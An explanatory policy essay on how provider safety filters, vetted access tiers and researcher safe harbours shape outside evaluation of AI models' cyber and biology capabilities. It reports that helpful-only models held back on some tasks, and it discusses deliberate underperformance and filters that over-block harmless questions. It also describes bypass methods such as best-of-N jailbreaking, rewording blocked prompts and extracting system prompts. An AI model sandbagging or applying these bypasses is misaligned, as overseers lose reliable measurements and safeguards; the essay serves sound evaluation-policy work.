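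An evaluator who wants to run an exploit-writing benchmark would need at least Red Team Access, a tier Anthropic designed for people who attack systems professionally. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must show a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Universities can apply to the programme, but a computer science group that builds benchmarks may have none of these.

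OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, which reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI requires Red for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Red is open to approved businesses. An independent researcher with Blue access would therefore test GPT-6.2 Astra with the same safeguards as any other customer.

Neither programme turns off every safeguard. OpenAI warns that some can still apply even with Daybreak Red. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent, and it tells members to expect some mistaken blocks on permitted work. CAISI's 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose would presumably still trigger the safeguards. A score from one of these programmes should be closer to the model's underlying capability than a score from an ordinary account,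 but the evaluator still has to count the blocked requests.

Evaluators may also have trouble fitting their work into the rules. Both companies let users test only systems they own or have permission to test, which should cover a simulated network that the evaluator built. Testing for clients is harder. Anthropic wants a separate application for each service, and OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak members extend their access to customers. Anthropic's standard terms cover independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw to the people who can fix it before making it public. OpenAI's guide has no rule on publishing benchmark scores, so an evaluator would be wise to settle this with the company before starting.

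An approved evaluator can also run a whole test with the filters on by mistake. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, and a script that calls GPT-6.1 Terra without naming the programme gets the standard safeguards. In Anthropic's developer console, an administrator has to assign the programme to a workspace. If an organisation exceeds the user limit for Red Team Access or Specialized Access, all its workspaces lose access until the number of users drops back within the limit, so the filters could return partway through a test. An evaluator could check by sending a few harmless prompts that the public filter reliably blocks, at the start and end of the run.

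### Biology programmes

OpenAI has two access routes for biologists. The first, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, is for vetted organisations that want to use its main models for life sciences work, and it asks applicants for details about themselves and their plans. The second is for GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life sciences research, which OpenAI opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, according to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that an organisation needs a Business or Enterprise agreement to request access and that only approved users receive it.

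A specialised model is of little use to someone who wants to know what a public model could do without its filters. If GPT-Rosalind answered the virus question correctly, that wouldn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra could. OpenAI's cyber models, such as GPT-6 Cyber, have the same problem. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is more informative because it has the same weights as Fable 5.2. Biomedical research organisations can apply to use it.

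### Credits for academics

Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (August 2026) offered scientists 10,000 subscriptions for one year. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, which allow five times the usage, cost $15 a month. A separate programme gives free credits to researchers on high-impact projects, and Anthropic extended it from mainly biology to other sciences.

Academic credits make testing cheaper, which helps university groups that pay for every request, but they usually leave an account's filters as they were. A biologist could use the credits to repeat a test many times, but that wouldn't narrow the worst-case bounds if the filter blocked the same questions every time. The account's ordinary terms also normally still govern how the company stores data and what researchers may publish.

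### Why permission attaches to the account

Permission has to attach to the account, so a researcher can't avoid the application by saying in the prompt that the work is authorised. One reason is that such a claim can increase refusals. Another is that the provider can't verify the claim, but can check an account holder's identity, employer and security controls, and withdraw access later.

Account status can also make a filter stricter. OpenAI has its models refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, and it monitors more of the surrounding context. An evaluator who sends thousands of attack prompts could be classed as higher risk. The test would then measure a more cautious system than ordinary users get, and a second evaluator with a new account might be unable to reproduce the result. Evaluators therefore need to record any special restrictions or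 permissions on their account.

### How much access do evaluators need?

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to give companies and evaluators a common vocabulary. Each level covers what the evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries with filters on or off, helpful-only versions, written reasoning, versions from earlier in training | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, token probabilities, the filters' decisions | Internal calculations, custom training methods, direct access to the filters |
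| Information | System prompt, broad outline of training data, safeguards and their performance, statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods, tool and sampling settings | Contents of datasets, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Even AL1 lets the evaluator switch the filters off. The programmes for professionals give less access than AL1, since they reduce some safeguards and leave others in place. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models with significantly greater capabilities. They would use AL3 when a decision about release depends on the results.

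AL2 would solve several of the measurement problems that filters cause. The single "bio" label doesn't show whether Fable 5's narrow bioweapons filter or its broad biology filter stopped the virus question, but an evaluator who could see the filters' decisions would know. Token probabilities would also make tests more precise. The evaluator could read off the probability the model gives to C instead of asking the question 100 times and counting how often the model picks it.

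AL3 would let evaluators look inside the model for signs that it is holding back. Charnock and colleagues report that researchers have found such methods useful on open models, but that no outside evaluator has piloted AL3 on a closed one. The evidence that AL3 would give better results for closed models is therefore indirect.

### What the EU code asks for

The levels are partly an attempt to interpret the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code gives three descriptions of what may count as appropriate, and Charnock and colleagues match each to a level: "best practice" to AL1, "the state of the art" to AL2, and "more innovative" methods to AL3.

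Some of the code's terms are fairly specific. According to Charnock and colleagues:

- **Measure 3.5** requires companies to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, along with the models' written reasoning, so that they can monitor risks after release.
- **Appendix 3.3** calls for tests of how well the safeguards work, including under attack.
- **Appendix 3.4** treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. It also calls for information such as the system prompt and past test results where appropriate.

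Measure 3.5 concerns monitoring after release, so the case for filters-off testing before release depends on an inference. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies probably owe pre-release evaluators the same versions because the security risks and costs are similar. This reading is sensible, but a company could dispute it. The researchers acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that following best practice may not be enough to comply. The "fewest" safety mitigations could also still include some, so a company might supply a model with its filters off but its refusal training intact.

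The code calls for 20 business days, or four working weeks, which is much longer than evaluators have been getting. The testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than one working week, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 days. But over a longer testing period, a company may keep changing the model and then release something different from what the evaluators tested.

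The code's access terms would mostly help evaluators who assess serious risks. A firm that ranks models for software buyers would probably get little from them.

### The UK institute's tests with safeguards off

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, shows how much an unfiltered test can reveal. The institute built a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks, called Zero Energy. It imitates a company network whose design had gone through a security review. The builders planted no way in, so the model had to find one itself.

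AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed an older range, which imitated a small, weakly defended network, until April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

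The institute tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled. An outsider with an ordinary account might have missed this jump, because the public filters could have stopped every model partway through the attack.

Twelve successes in 12 runs also suggest that the true success rate is high. If the runs were independent and that rate were below 78%, a perfect record would happen less than 5% of the time. But that figure applies only to this network and the conditions of this test. A setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching for intruders. A real company might notice a five-hour attack and stop it.

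The Zero Energy result also doesn't show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, because it covers only the model's hacking ability. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into giving disallowed cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The newer model was better at hacking but also harder to misuse on those tests, and anyone estimating the risk to companies needs to know both.

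In an unfiltered test, a success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. A model that breaks into a network clearly has the ability to do so. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed, it may have lacked the skill, or it could have declined a step because of its refusal training. The evaluator has to read the transcripts to find out which happened.

### When a helpful-only model holds back

A helpful-only model should avoid that uncertainty, but Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5 still held back on a small fraction of tasks. The company judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

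That judgement is reasonable if the model's score is far from the level that would cause concern. Suppose a helpful-only model scores 60% on a test of 100 dangerous tasks, and reviewers find that it held back on four of the tasks it failed. Its true score could be as high as 64%. The difference doesn't matter if the company's threshold is 80%, but it could change the decision if the threshold is 62%. Reviewers may also miss some cases, since an answer in which the model held back can look like an ordinary mistake.

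Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not directly compared the helpful-only version with the final model. The two were trained differently, so their abilities may differ for reasons unrelated to refusals. The helpful-only score could therefore overstate or understate the abilities of the model customers use. An evaluator with access to both could test them on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, where neither has a reason to refuse. Matching scores would suggest, but not prove, that the two are equally good at the dangerous tasks.

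Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the model's written reasoning, which can help them distinguish a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a real lack of ability. For instance, the reasoning might show that a model worked out the right mutation in the virus question and then withheld it. If the reasoning doesn't show that the model withheld an answer, the evaluator would need to try fine-tuning or examine the model's internal calculations.

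### What the provider keeps

Evaluators who get past the filters may still object to the provider storing their questions. At launch, Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 covered even organisations that normally have zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, a common attack, somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. Each variation may look harmless alone, so the company wants to analyse them together.

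By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can see them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

These protections did not satisfy the ARC Prize Foundation. A test with secret questions loses its value if they leak, because a developer could then train a model on them. The foundation had no way to confirm that the questions had been deleted, so it would have had to trust the company it was evaluating.

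Safety evaluators' work can also resemble an attack. A careful test of refusals sends the same dangerous request in many wordings, as best-of-N jailbreaking does. Anthropic's systems could flag the test, and the company might then keep the questions for longer than 30 days and show them to a reviewer. For a restricted set of hazardous biology prompts, that may be a bigger concern than the standard 30-day retention.

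Anthropic requires data retention in its cyber programme too, except from organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models. The company is preparing a system that will let eligible customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, so customers have to arrange it separately.

Providers have a good reason to store more data from accounts with fewer filters. If they no longer block dangerous requests, monitoring is one of the few ways left to catch someone who misuses the access. But evaluators may then have to choose between an unfiltered test and a confidential one.

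### Why providers keep access narrow

The companies mainly argue that the same skill can help both defenders and attackers. A model that finds a software flaw so that a company can fix it could also find one for a criminal. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes its models as powerful aids for network defenders, but warns that malicious actors could use them to increase the scale and sophistication of their attacks. OpenAI sees vetting as one of several safeguards and doesn't expect it to stop all misuse.

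Evaluators can also be a risk. Charnock and colleagues note that someone with a helpful-only model could use it for a cyberattack, and that leaked records of successful ways past a filter would help criminals. An evaluator who works for several companies might also pass one company's secrets to another. Supervising outsiders takes staff time too.

This is a strong case against giving everyone an unfiltered model, but a weaker one against letting more evaluators test one under supervision. The company can keep the weights on its own servers, give each evaluator a temporary account and log every request. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably contain the risks and that companies could already provide AL2. Their argument relies mainly on experience in other industries, though, and a leaked method for making a pathogen could do more harm than most leaked business documents.

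Narrow access also gives companies a lot of power over who can check their work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) made a similar point about defenders, whose ability to compete increasingly depends on which models they can use. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* guide lists reasons for turning organisations away, including the legal environment they work in and whether they mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The company can also narrow or withdraw access later. An evaluator who depends on that access may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the company, even if the company never threatens to withdraw access.

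Some security researchers have turned to open models instead. They can then work without a provider's filter and without applying for access, and nobody else has to store their prompts. But they are testing a different model, so finding that GLM-5.2 can write a particular exploit doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra can. Researchers who test closed models without the provider's permission may face suspension or legal action.

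Governments are also competing for early access. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for its highest cyber tier, and in September 2026 the US government reportedly asked to test models ahead of the UK institute. Going first matters when testing time is short. If a company allowed four weeks for testing before a release and one government had the first two to itself, the other would have ten working days, half of what is appropriate for most tests under the EU code. The second government would also have less time to persuade the company to fix any problems it found.

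## Would a safe harbour for researchers solve the problem?

An evaluator who tests a closed model from an ordinary account may need to send prompts that the provider's terms forbid, and a provider that notices them can suspend the account or even sue. A safe harbour is a provider's promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. It would probably lead to more tests and franker reports, but the provider could keep this promise and still use filters that block every question about viruses.

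### The proposal

The best-known proposal for a safe harbour is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.) It borrows the idea from computer security, where many companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. To follow the policy, researchers must test only the listed systems, leave other people's data alone, and keep any flaw secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. In return, the company promises not to sue them. In 2022, the US Department of Justice also announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

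These protections mostly cover traditional security problems, such as a flaw that lets someone into another person's account. They generally don't cover getting a chatbot to produce hate speech or ignore its safety training. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to make two voluntary commitments that would extend the protections to any behaviour the usage policy forbids.

The legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers. The company would waive claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. It would also exempt the research from any company terms that prohibit it. A company can't waive criminal law, though, so a researcher who deliberately generated illegal images could still face prosecution.

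The technical safe harbour protects accounts. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to run it:

- **Approval in advance.** Universities or nonprofits would decide which researchers qualify, and would answer for any misuse of the API keys they hand out. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.
- **Appeal afterwards.** A researcher who lost an account could ask for a review, ideally by someone independent, under published criteria and within a set time such as 30 days.

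They also sketched a combination in which researchers would register their API key, affiliation, timetable and sensitive topics before starting. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff could check whether the prompts that triggered the flag matched the registered plan.

Companies already had researcher access programmes, but Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute for a safe harbour. The programmes were underfunded, and some applicants never heard back. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped. A company that picks its own examiners can favour people who share its views, even unintentionally.

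An open letter accompanied the paper. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. ARVA, an AI risk organisation that supported the letter, summarised its main request as basic protections and more equitable access for good-faith research.

### How the threat of suspension changes the data

Fear of losing an account can distort a study before the evaluator sends any prompts. Longpre and colleagues collected experiences from informal discussions with people who test AI systems. Some researchers chose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or tested text because images were more likely to cause trouble. Many waited to see what happened to the first team that tried something. Others shared their most sensitive findings only with close contacts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added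 that researchers may worry about their chances of being hired by the companies they test.

Filter blocks leave a record that can be counted, but a reader can't see this kind of loss in the published data. Suppose the evaluator in the biology example first wrote 110 questions, then dropped the ten most sensitive to protect the account. The published test has 100 questions, 20 of them blocked, with worst-case bounds of 72% and 92%. For the original 110 questions, the bounds are about 65% and 93%.

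Suspensions can also affect which companies researchers study. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a study of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment, partly because it worked best in Chinese and partly because repeated failed attempts led to suspension. They ran only a smaller test of Ernie, so they had less data on Baidu than on OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, where they reported no such trouble.

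Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he reported that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Southen, who later co-wrote the safe harbour proposal, opened two more accounts to finish the work. Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had also suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

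This evidence shows that self-censorship and suspensions happen, but not how often. The discussions left out anyone the risk had kept out of the field, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. On the other hand, the people who described the problem wanted companies to change their rules, and they acknowledged that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. The Copyright Office also found many studies of hosted models that had gone ahead without apparent difficulty.

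### What companies offered in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies. This table shows the parts that matter most to a researcher who fears a ban.

| Company | Legal protection for researchers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave reasons for enforcement | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
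| Anthropic | Security only | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security only | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No formal promise, but allowed stress testing | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | In general terms | No |
| Inflection | None | No | In general terms | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI added academic safety research to its safe harbour after seeing a draft of the proposal, although the exact scope remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. That weakens the promise considerably, because a company that dislikes a finding could withdraw the protection after the researcher has relied on it.

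None of the seven providers gave users a specific reason for blocking a particular prompt. Anthropic's API now attaches category labels to most blocks, which is an improvement for evaluators and did not require Anthropic to promise researchers anything.

### The request for a copyright exemption

Some researchers tried to get legal protection from the US government instead. Every three years, the Copyright Office considers exemptions to Section 1201. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked for one for research on bias in generative AI. Supporters, including several of the safe harbour's co-authors, wanted to widen it to cover other harmful outputs. A section of the Justice Department wrote to stress the value of such research. Groups representing app developers and the entertainment industry objected that the exemption was too broad and that terms of service were the real obstacle.

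The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption in October 2024. The Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full, according to the office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright, but she concluded that an exemption wouldn't help because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their services. She quoted Longpre and colleagues' own statement that legal safe harbours "do not prevent account suspensions".

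She also doubted that the researchers' usual methods broke Section 1201 in the first place:

- **Opening a new account after a ban.** The researcher still logs in with valid credentials, and most district courts have held that this isn't circumvention.
- **Working around rate limits.** Researchers often just wait longer between requests, which is closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it.
- **Using jailbreak prompts.** The system processes them like any other prompt. Filters also let through an almost infinite variety of prompts, so they don't work like a lock on a copyrighted program.

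Evaluators therefore lost the case but learned that rewording the virus question until it gets past a filter probably doesn't violate Section 1201. Another government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, disagreed on one point. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden system prompt would count as circumvention. An evaluator might want to do this to find out whether a provider had added instructions that change the answers.

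The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the ruling's clarification but pointed out that researchers still had no safe harbour and could face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), a Copyright Office official told reporters that the decision wasn't a judgement on the research itself, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

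The U.S. Copyright Office has sorted the requests for the next round of exemptions into ten classes, and supporters must file their first evidence by December 7, 2026 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Anyone seeking an exemption for AI research would need a concrete example of a study that somebody abandoned because of Section 1201. The Register found no such example in 2024. Even if a request succeeded, companies could still suspend accounts.

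### Congress and flaw reporting

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, three of the co-authors called on Congress to enable independent research (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). They argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. They also argued that small corporate safety teams can't examine every risk of a general-purpose model, while thousands of university researchers are eager to help.

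A law could bind companies that would never offer a safe harbour voluntarily, and it could protect researchers from criminal charges as well as lawsuits. It could also require more than a safe harbour does, for instance by making providers indicate when a filter has blocked a request.

In 2025 Longpre and other researchers proposed standard forms for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept reports about all kinds of flaws, and a shared system for alerting other developers whose models have the same problem. Evaluators could use these channels to report a filter that keeps blocking harmless gene-therapy questions. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy said that company disclosure policies at the time of the copyright ruling generally excluded flaws unrelated to security. An overbroad filter would therefore often not have clearly qualified.

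### What companies offer in 2026

The closest thing to an industry standard is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne launched in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. HackerOne customers that adopt the safe harbor agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them.

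This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The announcement doesn't mention account suspensions or filters, though an exemption from the terms might prevent some suspensions. The safe harbour also covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls. If a company adopted it for a service built on another developer's model, that developer could still object to the testing. HackerOne lists Anthropic among the organisations that use its platform, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted this safe harbour.

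The largest developers have kept more control over who tests their models, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI chooses members of its red-teaming network from applicants and commissions their work, which can be as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers studying safety and misuse can apply separately. OpenAI also invites anyone to report security flaws and rewards some reports through a bug bounty.

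Anthropic's disclosure policy protects people who test its systems for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. CyberScoop reports that testers may do only the minimum needed to prove the vulnerability exists, and must coordinate with the company before publishing. These rules make sense for security, where one working example proves the flaw, but they fit benchmarks badly because an evaluator may need thousands of runs to estimate a refusal rate, as Wintermute and colleagues did. An evaluator who finds that a model refuses too many harmless questions may also not have a "vulnerability" to report.

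### A protected researcher still gets blocked

Longpre and colleagues knew about the filters and noted how hard it is for outsiders to tell what stopped an answer. Their introduction describes the technical safe harbour as protection from "moderation or suspension", and moderation could include filters. But the commitment they drafted for companies is narrower, and a company could sign it without turning off any filters. It asks for reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, an access programme with independent review, appeals, and reinstatement after a mistake.

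The biology test shows how much each part of the promise would help. Suppose the provider suspends any account after ten blocks, and the 20 questions its filter blocks are spread evenly through the test. The evaluator loses the account halfway through, with 36 correct answers, 10 blocked questions and 50 unsent. The score on the full test could be from 36% to 96%. With protection from suspension, the evaluator could finish the test and narrow the range to 72–92%, but narrowing it further would require a way past the filter.

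A legal safe harbour might help, since it would let the evaluator try to get around the filter without fear of a lawsuit. If rewording got 8 of the 20 blocked questions through and the model answered 6 of them correctly, the range of possible scores would shrink to 78–90%. However, a reworded question may be easier or harder than the original, and the ones that get through may well be the least sensitive. The evaluator would also have to keep the working bypasses secret.

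The promise not to penalise accounts could also help where a provider filters requests more strictly from accounts it considers risky, as OpenAI does with cyber requests. If the provider counted stricter filtering as a penalty, a registered researcher would at least face the same filter throughout the test.

To recover the remaining answers, companies would have to add a filter exemption to the safe harbour. The registration form that Longpre and colleagues sketched could support this, because it already links an API key to a list of sensitive topics. A provider could switch off its biology filter for that key on those topics until an agreed date. The safe harbour would then be much more like the vetted access programmes and would raise the same arguments about who deserves access.

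### Misusers, good faith and published findings

The most obvious objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose protection, even if they claimed to be a researcher. They also expect affiliation checks to keep out the vast majority of malicious users.

Checking afterwards whether someone was a real researcher works well for a legal safe harbour, which doesn't help a misuser get any answers they couldn't already get. It works less well for protection from suspension, because a company might hesitate to ban someone who is steadily working their way past a filter. It hardly works for a filter exemption, because by the time a reviewer decides that somebody wasn't a real researcher, they may already have the instructions they wanted. For dangerous biology, the provider would need to vet people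 first, and probably monitor them as well.

Vetting by affiliation could exclude independent researchers. The sketch includes a check on whether an account belongs to a recognised research institution. Southen, an independent artist, might have failed it, even though his work is one of the main examples in the paper. Letting universities choose the researchers would reduce companies' favouritism but could still exclude people outside universities.

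Someone also has to decide what good faith means. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company mustn't have the final word, and want researchers to be able to justify their conduct in court or to an independent reviewer. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the guide to its general security framework, refers disagreements to common best practices in security research. AI evaluation has fewer agreed practices. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they disagreed about basic matters, such as when to warn a company and whether to publish prompts. Until the field settles more of these, reviewers will have to use their own judgement, and cautious researchers may still avoid difficult topics.

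Companies may also worry that published findings could cause harm. Under the proposal, researchers would report a flaw promptly and usually keep the details secret for 90 days, or longer if releasing them would be illegal. Ninety days may be enough time to fix a bug in a website, but it may not be enough to make a model resist a whole family of jailbreaks. Publishing capability scores is less risky because evaluators can leave out the prompts.

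Longpre and colleagues acknowledge a tension between admitting more researchers and making sure they all respect confidentiality. They also write that the counterarguments deserve fuller engagement and more empirical study. The Register of Copyrights was also concerned that researchers would be using someone else's servers. Running a large model is expensive, and if the law let outsiders bypass a provider's limits, the provider might offer less free or cheap access to everyone.

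### Comparing four remedies

Legal protection, protection from suspension, filter exemptions and mandatory labelling would each repair a different part of the data.

| Remedy | What it would repair | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | Topics that researchers avoid, and results they withhold, for fear of a lawsuit | Suspensions and filter blocks |
| Protection from suspension | Studies that end early, and prompts that researchers drop to save an account | Filter blocks |
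| Filter exemption | Answers that the filter would have stopped | Refusals by the model itself |
| Mandatory labelling | Blocks, fallbacks and weakened answers that evaluators mistake for the model's own work | The missing answers |

Labelling is the best place to start, because it would help every evaluator without anyone having to decide who counts as a researcher. A label would have to include the type of filter, the model that answered, and whether the provider deliberately weakened the answer. Providers can object that this information also helps attackers, and outsiders would struggle to catch a company that left a label off. Legal protection would help outsiders detect missing labels, since looking for hidden interference can involve probing that terms of service forbid.

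Protection from suspension should come next for evaluators who work on sensitive topics. It is riskier than labelling but much less risky than a filter exemption, because the filters stay on. Exemptions are worth the extra risk mainly when someone needs to know what a model can do in a dangerous field, and a small number of vetted evaluators could do much of that work.

Even evaluators with an exemption would benefit from a promise that the provider won't suspend their ordinary accounts, because testing the public version properly means sending it prompts the provider wants to block.
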